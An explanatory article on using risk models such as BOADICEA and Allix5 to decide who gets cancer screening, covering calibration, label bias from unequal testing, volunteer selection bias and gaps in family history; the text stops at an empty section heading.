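# Algorithmic risk stratification for cancer screening: unequal errors, false reassurance, and the use of family history and lifestyle data

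## How a risk score decides who is screened

Cancer screening tests people without symptoms to find a cancer, or a growth that may become one, while treatment still has a good chance of working. Examples include mammograms for breast cancer and low-dose CT scans for lung cancer. Most people who attend do not have the disease, so a programme exposes many healthy people to some harm to help a few a great deal. A false alarm leads to more scans, weeks of worry and sometimes a biopsy. Overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm, leads to unnecessary surgery or drugs. Screening also misses some cancers. Cancers found between scheduled screens, usually because of symptoms, are called interval cancers.

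The balance of harm and benefit in screening depends heavily on how common the cancer is among the people a programme invites. Risk stratification is meant to improve that balance. The programme groups people by their estimated risk of cancer and offers each group different screening. People in the high-risk group might start younger or have more sensitive scans. People in the low-risk group are screened less, later or not at all, and some of them will still develop cancer.

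### Age, simple rules and estimated risk

Most screening programmes select people by age. The UK offers mammograms from 50, and Policy@Manchester (2025) reported that about 20% of new breast cancers occur in women under that age. An age rule is cheap to administer and needs only a date of birth, but it treats a 45-year-old whose mother and sister both had breast cancer the same as any other 45-year-old.

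A simple rule adds one or two facts to a person's age. In the United States, eligibility for lung screening depends on age and smoking history. In England, family doctors refer younger women for specialist breast assessment if their family history meets criteria from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service.

The more ambitious option is a risk model, a formula or machine-learning system that estimates a person's probability of cancer from data about them. Frost, Ficorella and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of NICE criteria with the BOADICEA multifactorial risk model*, compared one such model with the family-history rule, using data on 1,258 women under 50. BOADICEA, developed at Cambridge, combines family history with lifestyle, reproductive history and genetic information. According to the University of Cambridge,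 the NICE criteria would refer 1.4% of women under 50, a group that would include 4.4% of the women who develop breast cancer within ten years. Full BOADICEA assessment of every woman would refer 26.5% and include 34.8% of those who develop the disease. The main reason for the difference is that 73% of the women under 50 who developed breast cancer had no family history of it.

BOADICEA identifies about eight times as many future cases as the NICE family-history criteria, but refers about nineteen times as many women. Women who meet the NICE criteria are about three times as likely as average to develop breast cancer (4.4% of cases divided by 1.4% of women), while those BOADICEA refers are only about 1.3 times as likely (34.8% divided by 26.5%). The model still misses roughly two thirds of the women who get cancer. These are estimates from a modest sample of volunteers. One outside expert,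 whose comments the Science Media Centre published, saw substantial value in the fuller assessment but thought that, given the statistical uncertainty, the share of cases the NICE criteria miss should be given as "up to ~92%" rather than 95%.

### From data to offer

A clinic using a risk model to assess a 42-year-old woman first collects her answers to a questionnaire, and perhaps her medical records, a mammogram or a saliva sample. The model turns these data into a score. For screening, the score should be an absolute risk, which is the probability that she develops the cancer within a stated time. Many models start from the average risk at her age and multiply it up or down according to her risk factors. If the average ten-year risk is 1.5% and her factors together double it, her absolute ten-year risk is 3%.

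The programme then compares that figure with a threshold, the estimated risk at which it offers a given form of screening. Policy@Manchester notes that NICE recommends earlier screening for women whose ten-year risk is 3% or more. Our woman qualifies for mammograms in her forties at 3.0%, but would have to wait until 50 if her estimate were 2.9%, even without any meaningful difference in her body.

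Different people usually control these steps. In May 2025 the US devices regulator, the FDA (2025), authorised Allix5, software from Clairity that estimates five-year breast cancer risk, as a percentage, from an ordinary screening mammogram. The authorisation covers the percentage but excludes any recommendation about care. Doctors choose the threshold, and US guidelines commonly use a five-year risk of 1.7% or 3%. The time window matters because 3% over five years is a much higher risk than 3% over ten.

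### Judging a score on 10,000 people

The table below shows an invented model applied to 10,000 people, 200 of whom get cancer within five years.

| Model's five-year estimate | People | Average estimate | Get cancer | Do not get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 6,000 | 1.0% | 60 | 5,940 |
| 2% to 3% | 2,000 | 2.5% | 50 | 1,950 |
| Over 3% | 2,000 | 4.5% | 90 | 1,910 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2.0% | 200 | 9,800 |

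Suppose the programme sets its threshold at 3% and screens only the 2,000 people above it. Sensitivity is the share of people who get cancer whom the model had placed above the threshold, here 90 of 200, or 45%. The other 110 are false negatives. Specificity is the matching figure for people who stay free of cancer: 7,890 of 9,800 fall below the threshold, about 81%. The number needed to screen is how many people the programme selects for each cancer case among them, and a lower number means greater efficiency. It is 2,000 divided by 90, or about 22, against 50 if the programme screened everyone. (All of this describes the selection. The scan itself will miss some of the 90.)

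Lowering the threshold to 2% raises sensitivity to 70%, because 140 of the 200 cancers now lie above it. Specificity drops to 61%, and the number needed to screen rises to 29. No change in threshold improves all three measures together unless the model improves.

Two further measures of the model do not depend on any threshold. The first is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks people who get cancer above those who do not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who gets cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The three bands in the table give about 0.67.

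Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model ranks people well but is poorly calibrated, the wrong number of people can be sent for screening. The table's model is perfectly calibrated. For example, it predicts that 1.0% of 6,000 people, or 60, will get cancer, and 60 of them do. If every estimate were doubled, the ranking would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.67, but everyone in the middle band would have an estimate above 4% and cross the 3% threshold.

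The FDA's decision summary for Allix5, reproduced in Innolitics' *Allix5*, reports both measures. The main test used 77,511 mammogram exams from 44,112 patients at five US sites. The AUROC was 0.70, against a goal of 0.64 that the developers took from the performance of traditional risk models. To check calibration, the analysts divided the exams into tenths by predicted risk. The average prediction was 0.91% in the lowest tenth, where the observed rate was 0.67%, and 9.05% in the highest, where the observed rate was 9.19%. Based on the observed rates, the top tenth held about 29% of the cancers and the bottom four tenths about 16%. The score sorts women usefully by risk, but it is far from separating those who will get cancer from those who won't.

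The model performed worse when the analysts excluded women diagnosed with cancer within 90 days of a suspicious reading of the same mammogram. The AUROC fell to 0.66, and in the top tenth of scores the model predicted a rate of 8.65%, compared with an observed rate of 5.73%. The FDA accepted this because guidelines already recommend extra measures at risks well below 5%, so an exaggerated high score would seldom change anyone's care. The product's label now warns doctors about scores above 5%. The FDA's reasoning seems sound for this product, since calibration matters most near the threshold, where a small error changes what people are offered.

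### A wrong estimate and an unlucky outcome

If a model correctly gives 1,000 people a 1% risk of cancer, about 10 of them will get it, though chance could easily make it 5 or 15. Each of those people may reasonably feel that the model failed, even though their estimate was right. All 110 false negatives in the table are people who got cancer after a low but accurate risk estimate.

If 1,000 people receive a risk estimate of 1% and 25 of them get cancer, the estimate was too low and should have been 2.5%. A single case can't reveal this error, because some people with a correct estimate of 1% also get cancer. The programme has to count outcomes across everyone who received similar scores. Allix5's results include a small example. In the fifth decile of exams, the average prediction was 1.99% and the observed rate was 2.54%, or about 25 cancers per 1,000 exams instead of the predicted 20.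 The confidence interval for the gap excluded zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A risk model can be accurate on average and still be wrong for some of the people it scores. Suppose a model estimates a 1% risk for each of 1,000 people, but 100 of them have a strong family history that the model leaves out and a true risk of 3%, while the other 900 have a risk of about 0.8%. The group still produces about 10 cancers, so the model passes a calibration check. But the estimate for the 100 is a third of what it should be, and data on family history would have shown the error. Researchers therefore also check calibration and sensitivity separately for different groups.

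These failures need different remedies. Analysts can correct a model whose estimates run low, and a programme can collect missing information. But some people whose risk is correctly estimated as low will still develop cancer. Their number falls only if the programme lowers the threshold or uses a model that better distinguishes who will develop cancer. Otherwise, people given a low score need to know that they could still develop the disease. The FDA's order for Allix5 lists two separate hazards: a falsely low output, and a patient who misreads a low result by "considering low risk to be negligible" and then goes without standard screening.

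### The models in use in late 2026

BOADICEA is the best-established example of a model built on questionnaires and family history. Clinicians use it through a web tool called CanRisk. Clinical genetics services across the UK use CanRisk, according to a study entry in the ISRCTN registry. NICE's *Update information* records that in May 2026 NICE added CanRisk's name to three recommendations in its familial breast cancer guideline. But the guideline does not specify which tool should estimate a woman's risk of developing the disease, and NICE has set up a review to compare the candidates. Use by family doctors is at an earlier stage. The *CanRisk-GP protocol* describes a feasibility study that invites women aged 40 to 49 from five to eight practices around Cambridge.

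Other models draw on existing health records and blood tests, which makes them cheap to run on whole populations. *Machine learning predicts hepatocellular carcinoma risk from routine clinical data* describes a model for the most common form of liver cancer. Its developers built it on UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers, and tested it on the American All of Us cohort. Some record-based tools instead estimate whether a patient has cancer now. The algorithms in Queen Mary University of London's *New algorithms can help GPs predict which of their patients have undiagnosed cancer* do this by combining seven routine blood tests with symptoms and medical history. Existing heart-disease calculators may also help predict cancer risk. HDR UK's *Existing cardiovascular disease risk prediction tools could aid cancer prevention* reports that, in data on more than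 five million people, they estimated the risk of common cancers about as well as a specialist cancer calculator did. The use of any of these tools to choose whom to screen is still at the research stage.

Models that read scans have reached the market fastest. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston began using Clairity Breast, the commercial name of Allix5, in February 2026, when the first patient received a score (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Clairity Breast cannot analyse 3D mammograms, which more than 90% of US facilities can now perform. In November the FDA cleared a rival that can, DeepHealth's Mammo Risk (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk*, 2026). For lung cancer, Sybil, built by researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, estimates future risk from a single CT scan. These models differ from detection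 software, which looks for disease that is already there. Such software includes the chest X-ray tools in half of England's hospital trusts, which the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) describes as a second pair of eyes for radiologists.

Authorisation means that a score meets a standard of accuracy for its stated use, but not that receiving a score helps people live longer or better. Schwitzer (2026), in *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction*, quotes the family physician Kenny Lin on an AI mammogram test that Everlywell sells to the public for $249 without a doctor's order. Lin objects that nobody yet knows whether more accurate prediction improves outcomes. He points out that in trials, risk-reducing drugs such as tamoxifen cut diagnoses of breast cancer but not deaths from it.

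The remaining kind of model uses a polygenic score, which combines the small effects of many common genetic variants on disease risk. A laboratory counts how many copies of each variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2), multiplies each count by a weight from earlier genetic studies, and adds up the results. The score is usually combined with other risk factors. BOADICEA accepts one as an input, the Cambridge feasibility study collects saliva to calculate one, and the American WISDOM trial of risk-based breast screening also used one. PHG Foundation's *What the BOADICEA breakthrough means for health policy* (2026) describes polygenic scores as divisive because some clinicians value the added precision, while others doubt that the gain is large enough to matter or that it holds across ancestries.

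### About 500 models for 20 cancers

The broadest recent attempt to find out which data best predict cancer came in October 2026, at the congress of the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO). Paul-Henry Koop of the Technical University of Dresden and his colleagues built about 500 machine-learning models to predict 20 common cancers from medical history, lifestyle, blood tests, genetic data and metabolomic data (measurements of small molecules in the blood). Europa Press' *Los modelos de aprendizaje automático podrían ayudar a identificar a personas* (2026) reports that the team trained the models on 463,620 UK Biobank participants, 57,055 of whom developed cancer over roughly 18 years. The team then tested the models on participants from Scotland and Wales, on 42,036 people in All of Us, and on more than three million people in the Japanese database JMDC.

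The AUROC for a combined outcome at 15 years was 0.83, compared with 0.70 for Allix5, but the two figures measure performance on different tasks. The combined outcome included only cancers whose risk routine clinical data could estimate, which excluded the hardest ones. Allix5 was used for a single cancer that is hard to predict. Age probably also contributes a good deal to the higher AUROC. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, and ranking a 68-year-old above a 42-year-old raises a model's AUROC, even though a rule based on age alone would rank them the same way.

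Prediction was promising for lung, oesophageal and liver cancer but more limited for breast, ovarian and cervical cancer. This is roughly what one would expect from the inputs, since smoking, drinking and liver damage show up in records and blood tests years before a tumour appears. Routine data predict breast cancer poorly, which helps explain why models that use images and genetic data have been developed for breast screening.

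Genetic and metabolomic data improved performance only slightly. This agrees with *Multiomics biomarkers were not superior to clinical variables for pan-cancer screening* (2024), which also used UK Biobank. A programme deciding where to spend money could reasonably start with the records and blood tests it already has, at least for the cancers they predict well.

Koop's team also reported that its models beat traditional statistical methods, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Predicting time-to-first cancer diagnosis across multiple cancer types*, a Cox model, the standard regression method for the time until an event, did better than the machine-learning alternatives on 46 ordinary variables. For lung cancer, it reached a C-index of 0.813, a measure similar to the AUROC. Marco Lorenzi, a research director at the French institute Inria who commented on the ESMO study, wanted more validation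 of the models' reliability, their performance in other populations and their possible biases.

The Dresden team excluded cancers diagnosed in the first year of follow-up so that undiagnosed disease would not inflate the results. Performance for acute myeloid leukaemia and multiple myeloma, two cancers of the blood and bone marrow, still fell as the prediction window lengthened. The researchers think some short-term predictions may reflect early signs of tumours that were already present, and the same could be true of other risk models.

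## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

When the Dresden team dropped first-year cancers, it changed what its models learned to predict. Every developer makes such choices. A model's label is the recorded outcome it is trained to predict. For cancer, the label is usually a diagnosis within a set number of years, because hospitals and cancer registries already record diagnoses. But a diagnosis requires both a cancer and a doctor who looks for it. If doctors look harder in some groups than in others, the model learns that difference along with any real difference in risk. This problem is called label bias, and testing the model against the same records won't reveal it.

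### Two groups with the same risk

Suppose two groups have the same rate of cancer, but people in Group B find it harder to see a doctor. Some people in Group B who have cancer die of something else before anyone finds it, and others get their diagnosis after the study ends.

| Per 100,000 people a year | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True new cancers | 300 | 300 |
| Share that the records capture | 90% | 60% |
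| Recorded cancers | 270 | 180 |
| Model's prediction | 270 | 180 |
| Prediction divided by recorded cancers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prediction divided by true cancers | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 200, the programme screens Group A but not Group B, although their risk is identical. The model looks perfectly calibrated in both groups. Because Group B is not screened, the programme will find even fewer of its cancers, and a model retrained on the new records would rate the group's risk even lower. The 60% figure is deliberately severe. Real gaps in cancer records are probably smaller, because delayed diagnoses are usually still recorded in a later year.

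The harm depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. If the groups are the same size and no input distinguishes them, the model predicts 225 for everyone and both groups qualify. A reviewer who checked Group B separately would find 225 predicted cancers but only 180 recorded, and might wrongly conclude that the model overestimates that group's risk.

In an experiment on medical images described in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabelled a random 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy, then compared models trained on the corrupted labels with models trained on the correct ones. Where the groups were hard to tell apart from the images (an AUROC below 0.9), there was no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy the easier it was to distinguish.

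### Measuring what the records miss

To measure label bias directly, researchers need to know who has the disease, including people who were never diagnosed. This is rarely possible for cancer, since nobody scans and biopsies a whole population, but it is possible for conditions that blood tests can detect. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used the blood tests that UK Biobank ran on every participant at enrolment. Among 186,449 people, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes. The figure was 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anaemia.

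The team trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood results, with identical inputs, and used each to pick the 10% of undiagnosed people most worth testing. The best-performing type of model found 23% to 29% fewer cases when trained on diagnoses. For diabetes, the two versions found the same share of undiagnosed cases among white participants, but among non-white participants the version trained on diagnoses found 32% and the version trained on blood results found 89%. The blood-based version also selected far more non-white participants for testing, 74% of those undiagnosed compared with 26%, and only about 3% of those it selected had diabetic-range results. The blood measure tends to be higher in South Asian and Black people with the same glucose levels, which may account for part of the difference.

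Groups with poorer access to care don't always have fewer conditions on record. Anaemia was recorded more often among the most deprived and among non-white participants, and severity did not explain the difference. A reviewer therefore can't assume which group a biased label will harm.

The nearest equivalent for cancer is a British study of prostate screening, *Assessment of a Polygenic Risk Score in Screening for Prostate Cancer*. It offered a scan and biopsy to men whose polygenic risk scores were in the top tenth, whatever their level of PSA, the blood protein that usually prompts investigation. Of the 468 men who had both, 187 had cancer, and 103 of those cancers were serious enough to need treatment. The usual UK route to diagnosis would have missed 73 of the 103. Training data drawn from ordinary records would therefore have labelled those 73 men as healthy.

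### Correcting for unequal testing

Statisticians can partly correct a biased label by using information from outside the records. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, studied breast cancer in 54,746 younger women in UK Biobank, most of whom would not normally be offered mammograms. Their method jointly estimates each woman's risk and her chance of being tested, and requires the average risk to match the known frequency of the disease. For example, if doctors test 1,000 of 10,000 women and find 30 cancers, but national figures imply 60 cancers among the 10,000, the untested women must have the other 30. Without the national figure, the data would fit almost any number. The estimated risks predicted later diagnoses, but the national figure itself comes from diagnoses, and researchers can't tell from a single overall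 figure which group the missing cancers belong to.

*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the stage of disease at diagnosis to detect unequal testing. If one group's cases are diagnosed at an unusually late stage, doctors were probably testing that group less while the disease was early. The method estimates how many more people would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often as the best-monitored group. In simulations, the under-tested group had 34% more cases than an uncorrected model predicted, and the correction reduced this to 2%. The team also applied the method to kidney disease, where doctors test people with diabetes far more often than others. Nobody knows the true number of cases in those records, so the simulations are the stronger evidence.

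The simplest form of the method assumes that the disease progresses at the same speed in everyone. This is a strong assumption for cancer, because a late diagnosis can also reflect a faster-growing tumour. When the researchers simulated faster progression in the under-tested group, the corrected model was still better calibrated than the uncorrected one.

### Finding more cancer by looking harder

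Heavy testing distorts the label in the other direction by adding overdiagnosed cancers. PBS's *Too many cancer screens skew how we understand risk factors* describes an argument by the physicians Gilbert Welch and Otis Brawley that this makes family history look more dangerous than it is. Men whose fathers had prostate cancer get tested more, so doctors find more cancer in them. A 2016 study concluded that this extra testing had inflated the estimated effect of family history by nearly half. Cancer Health reports that Welch and Brawley think the same problem can affect melanoma and lung cancer, and want more research on what predicts death from cancer.

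Genetic scores may be less affected by differences in testing, at least where nobody has used them to decide whom to test. *Polygenic risk score and 20-year prostate cancer-specific mortality and survival* followed 19,607 men, most of whom had little early access to PSA testing. Men with above-median scores were diagnosed at 3.0 times the rate of the others and died of prostate cancer at 3.3 times the rate. If the score had mainly predicted harmless cancers, its link with death should have been much weaker than its link with diagnosis. The inclusion of harmless cancers in the diagnoses used for training is therefore a reason to check each predictor against an outcome such as death, but it doesn't show that every predictor is spurious.

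### Tumours that are already there

For diabetes, Jeong and colleagues could measure how often a diagnosis soon after enrolment reflects disease that was already present. Of the people whose diabetes first appeared in the records within a year of enrolment, 48% already had diabetic-range blood sugar when they enrolled, compared with 13% of those first recorded two to five years later.

Some tools are meant to detect existing disease. The models in *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)* estimate two-year risk of bowel cancer from changes in routine blood counts. A high score is a reason to investigate now, but it is less useful for deciding how often someone should attend screening over the next decade. A low score gives little reassurance about their risk eight years later.

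Excluding the first year's cases, as the Dresden team did, is a compromise. A slow-growing tumour may be present for much longer than a year, but a longer exclusion period removes cases needed to train the model. Repeating the analysis with exclusions of one, two and three years shows how much of a model's accuracy depends on early cases.

### When spending stood in for illness

In the best-known case of a biased label in medicine, US health systems used a commercial algorithm that predicted future health costs to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them for the same level of illness. Removing the disparity would have raised the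 Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a standard accuracy check would not have revealed the bias.

Adding more data can make this kind of error worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost using data released from the same study. One used 128 measures of current health, and the other also used past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have serious health needs, and more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending, but among people with the same recorded illnesses it may mostly reflect who gets care.

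The number of past PSA tests could similarly help a prostate cancer model predict a diagnosis while adding little about who has a dangerous tumour. But dropping every measure of healthcare use isn't a general solution, because these measures can be useful when the label is good. When Jeong and colleagues removed them from models trained on blood results, the models found fewer cases.

### Any cancer, advanced cancer, death or years of life

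Training a model to predict any cancer diagnosis gives it the most cases to learn from. But this target counts harmless and lethal tumours equally, which raises the predicted risk of people who are tested often or are prone to slow-growing cancers.

Advanced cancer is closer to what screening is meant to prevent. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a US model that predicts invasive breast cancer of stage II or higher, which researchers treat as a stand-in for death from the disease. This label raises the priority of groups whose cancers are aggressive or found late, such as Black women, in whom advanced breast cancer is about twice as common as in white women. The drawback is that there are few cases to learn from. Nearly 3.3 million mammograms from 931,186 women yielded 1,870 advanced cancers, compared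 with 11,534 that were not advanced. Deaths are even rarer, take longer to accumulate, and also depend on the quality of treatment.

None of these outcomes reflects how long a person would otherwise live. The invented example below compares two people who smoke, assuming that CT screening prevents 20% of lung cancer deaths.

| | Aged 78, with heart failure | Aged 60, otherwise healthy |
|---|---|---|
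| Chance of a lung cancer diagnosis | 5% | 2.5% |
| Chance of death from lung cancer without screening | 4% | 2% |
| Chance that screening prevents that death | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Years gained if it does | 5 | 20 |
| Average gain from screening | 15 days | 29 days |

The older person comes first if the programme ranks people by diagnoses or deaths, but the younger one does if it ranks them by years of life. *Life-Gained-Based Versus Risk-Based Selection of Smokers for Lung Cancer Screening* (2019) modelled the same choice for the United States, with 8.3 million places for current and former smokers. Choosing people by the years of life they stood to gain added 633,400 years in total, compared with 607,800 when choosing by lung cancer risk, but prevented 52,600 deaths instead of 55,000. Almost a fifth of the places went to different people. Those who gained a place were 59 on average, with 0.75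 other illnesses, while those who lost one were 75, with 3.7.

Selecting people by life-years greatly changes who gets screened, while gaining about 4% more life-years and preventing about 4% fewer deaths. A programme could reasonably choose either approach, but it should make the choice openly, because selection by life-years disadvantages people for being old or ill. The case for considering life expectancy is strongest when someone is unlikely to live long enough to benefit. *Mortality and Generalizability of the National Lung Screening Trial* compared older US veterans with participants in the trial that established the 20% reduction. The veterans died at higher rates than participants of similar age and smoking history, so screening may help them less than the trial suggests.

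According to *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups*, the American College of Chest Physicians recommends using an existing life-years model to inform eligibility for lung screening, although its use raises further questions where life expectancy differs by race. Estimates of life expectancy can also be biased. *Cancer Screening Among Older Adults Above 75 Years of Age* warns that they may not hold outside the populations they were derived from, and that health research under-represents marginalised groups.

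### Volunteers and absolute risk

Even a model trained on a perfect label gives the wrong absolute risk if the people in its data differ from the people a programme will invite. UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people, and 5.5% joined. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared those volunteers with census data for the invited population. Among the volunteers, 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the invited population, and 90% owned their homes, compared with 74%.

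UK Biobank volunteers also get less cancer than the general population. Li, Dite and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, counted 47,535 cancers, 10% fewer than the 52,840 expected from national rates. Cervical, lung, oesophageal, and head and neck cancers were each more than 30% below national rates. Prostate cancer and melanoma were about 20% above, possibly because health-conscious volunteers have more PSA tests and mole checks.

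If a model inherits a 30% shortfall, it estimates a 2.1% risk for people whose true risk is 3%, and a 3% threshold then excludes them. The shortfall can also mislead someone testing a model on the volunteers, because a model that is accurate for the general population will seem to exaggerate their risk. Li and colleagues suggest rescaling estimates to match national rates, but this can overcorrect. Lung cancer is rarer in UK Biobank partly because fewer volunteers smoke. A model that includes smoking already accounts for that part, so scaling its estimates up by the full shortfall would make them too high.

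Another common remedy is to take only relative risks, such as "twice the average", from the volunteers and apply them to national cancer rates. *Protein-truncating and rare missense variants in ATM and CHEK2* did this for two genes linked to cancer. This works if relative risks are the same in volunteers as in everyone else, an assumption that seems safer for genes than for habits. When van Alten and colleagues reweighted the volunteers to resemble the invited population, the estimated death rate of people who did no physical activity rose from 1.3 to 2.0 times that of the most active. Reweighting removed most of the bias they could measure, but it reduced the data's statistical power to that of a sample about a third of the size. Neither remedy corrects the label, because national rates also count only the cancers that doctors find.

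### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer should first check how the outcome was defined: which records it came from, which tumours it counts, how long follow-up lasted and which early cases the developers removed. The reviewer should then compare stage at diagnosis between groups. In the example of Groups A and B, suppose records capture every advanced cancer and miss only early ones, and each group has 90 advanced cases. Advanced disease then makes up a third of Group A's 270 recorded cancers but half of Group B's 180. That gap can reflect faster-growing tumours as well as missed early ones, but it is a reason to doubt that Group B's risk is really lower.

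The reviewer can also take people with the same score and compare a second outcome, such as advanced cancer or death, across groups. Obermeyer's team exposed the problem with costs this way. The comparison doesn't always need a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returned to the health-spending problem with a sample of 1,024 patients, and its method could identify the least biased of three candidate outcomes: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions.

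When nobody can measure the missing cases, the reviewer can calculate how many would change a decision. Group B's prediction of 180 reaches the threshold of 200 if the records include only 90% of its cancers, since 180 divided by 0.9 is 200. If the records miss more than one cancer in ten, the programme is excluding people who should qualify.

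## Collecting and using family history

Gaps in the data can distort a model's inputs as well as its label. Family history is one of the most informative inputs for several cancers, but it is often one of the least complete. It depends on what patients remember and report about their relatives' illnesses, and on whether someone records it.

### Why relatives' cancers predict risk

A family history of breast cancer raises a woman's risk two- to fourfold, depending on how many relatives had the disease and at what age, according to John, Canchola and colleagues (2019), in *Race/ethnicity and accuracy of self-reported female first-degree family history*. One reason is that some families carry rare variants in single genes, such as BRCA1 and BRCA2, that greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Each child of a carrier has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the variant. Relatives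 also share many common variants with small effects, and often share habits and surroundings. Huang, Gorfine and colleagues, in *Practical implementation of frailty models in Mendelian risk prediction*, observe that risk often still varies between families after a model accounts for the known mutations.

Some models use family history to estimate the chance that a person carries a harmful mutation. BRCAPRO does this for BRCA mutations, then converts the result into a risk of cancer. In an invented example, 1 person in 400 carries a mutation, and 25% of female carriers get breast cancer before 45, compared with 1% of other women. Among 40,000 women, 25 of the 100 carriers and 399 of the 39,900 others would get breast cancer before 45. A woman with breast cancer before 45 would therefore have a 25 in 424 chance of being a carrier, or about 6%. Her daughter's chance would be about half that,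 or about twelve times the general rate. If the mother had been diagnosed at 75, when breast cancer is common in women without mutations, the daughter's chance would be barely above 1 in 400.

A relative's young age at diagnosis also matters in families without a known mutation. *Increased cancer risks for relatives of very early-onset breast cancer cases* found raised risks among relatives whether or not the family had a BRCA mutation.

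### What a full history contains

A full family history records the relation to the patient, type of cancer and age at diagnosis for each relative who had cancer. *Combining Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Models* explains that BRCAPRO also uses the current age, or age at death, of relatives who never had cancer. This age matters because a grandmother who reached 85 without breast cancer provides mild evidence against a mutation, while an aunt who died in an accident at 30 provides almost none.

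In *Effect of Misreported Family History on Mendelian Mutation Prediction Models*, Katki (2004) showed that misreporting a relative's diagnosis usually distorts the estimated chance of a mutation more than misreporting an age does. Age errors can matter more under simple referral rules. If a clinic refers anyone with a relative diagnosed before 50, a patient who remembers the age as 52 instead of 48 loses her referral.

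Distant relatives can matter a good deal in families with many cancers. *BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation predictions using the BOADICEA and BRCAPRO models* studied high-risk French-Canadian families. In 19 of them, the first person tested carried a BRCA2 mutation. BOADICEA predicted 20.1 such carriers when it used every reported relative, but only 13.3 when the researchers cut the family trees off at second-degree relatives, such as grandparents and aunts.

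The extra detail adds much less in the general population, because most women have no strong family pattern for it to clarify. When Frost and colleagues removed all unaffected relatives from BOADICEA, the share of women under 50 who would be referred rose from 26.5% to 28.3%, and the share of ten-year breast cancers in that group rose from 34.8% to 37.1%. A programme that assesses everyone can probably skip many of the questions that a genetics clinic asks.

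### What families don't know

A woman at high risk can have no family history of breast cancer because she has few female relatives. If each female relative has a 10% chance of having had breast cancer, a woman with six such relatives has a 47% chance of a positive family history and a woman with two has a 19% chance, even if the two women have the same risk. Few datasets adjust for family size. *Correlation between family history and characteristics of breast cancer* lists it as a source of error in its own data.

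Adopted people may know nothing about their biological relatives, and people estranged from one parent may know only one side of the family. Some families stay in touch but don't talk about cancer. In *Unawareness of breast cancer family history among African women*, about a third of the women interviewed in three countries did not know whether at least one of their female relatives had had cancer. For mothers, sisters and daughters, the figure was below 10%.

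People who know that a relative had cancer often don't know the details. *Recognition of Lynch Syndrome Amongst Newly Diagnosed Colorectal Cancers* reports that 109 of 246 patients with bowel cancer had a family history of cancer, but that 76% of the 109 could not recall the type or the relative's age at diagnosis. Doctors rely partly on those details to recognise Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that causes bowel and other cancers.

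Migration separates people from relatives and from their medical records. *Family history of breast and ovarian cancer and triple negative subtype* cites research showing that immigrant groups report family history less accurately. In its own data, 17.3% of Hispanic women in the United States reported a family history of breast cancer, compared with 11.5% of women in Mexico. This gap could reflect a difference in risk, in awareness, or in both.

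### Checking patients' answers

John and colleagues asked 1,716 Californian women with breast cancer about their families, then asked 3,136 of their mothers and sisters directly. The patients had correctly identified 93% of the relatives with breast cancer. African American patients did about as well as non-Hispanic White patients (93.7% and 95.1%). The difference by English proficiency was larger, with patients who had limited English reporting 80% of the breast cancers recorded for their relatives in the state cancer registry, compared with 96% for patients who spoke English well.

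This is evidence against assuming that Black patients know less about their families. But the women had breast cancer and had joined a long-running family study, and both give relatives a reason to talk about cancer. In a general-population survey that the paper cites, people reported only 64.9% of breast cancers in their parents, siblings and children. Accuracy was also lower for other cancers. Even the Californian patients reported just 65% of the colorectal cancers that the registry recorded in their female relatives.

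Patients also report cancers that never happened. *Adaptation and pilot implementation of a hereditary cancer risk-assessment tool* (Makhnoon, Gurram and colleagues, 2025) compared 339 patients' questionnaires from a Dallas primary care clinic with the family trees that genetic counsellors later drew up. The two sources agreed for 67% of patients on whether a parent, sibling or child had had breast cancer. Each source recorded such a relative for about half the patients, so random answers would have agreed about 50% of the time. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. Patients reported some rarer patterns far more often than the counsellors did. For example, 52 patients reported a relative with cancer in both breasts, but the counsellors recorded only 10.

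The clinic referred patients to counselling only if their answers suggested a high risk. Anyone who wrongly answered "no" to everything never reached a counsellor, so the comparison can reveal exaggerated histories much more easily than missed ones.

### When "don't know" becomes "no"

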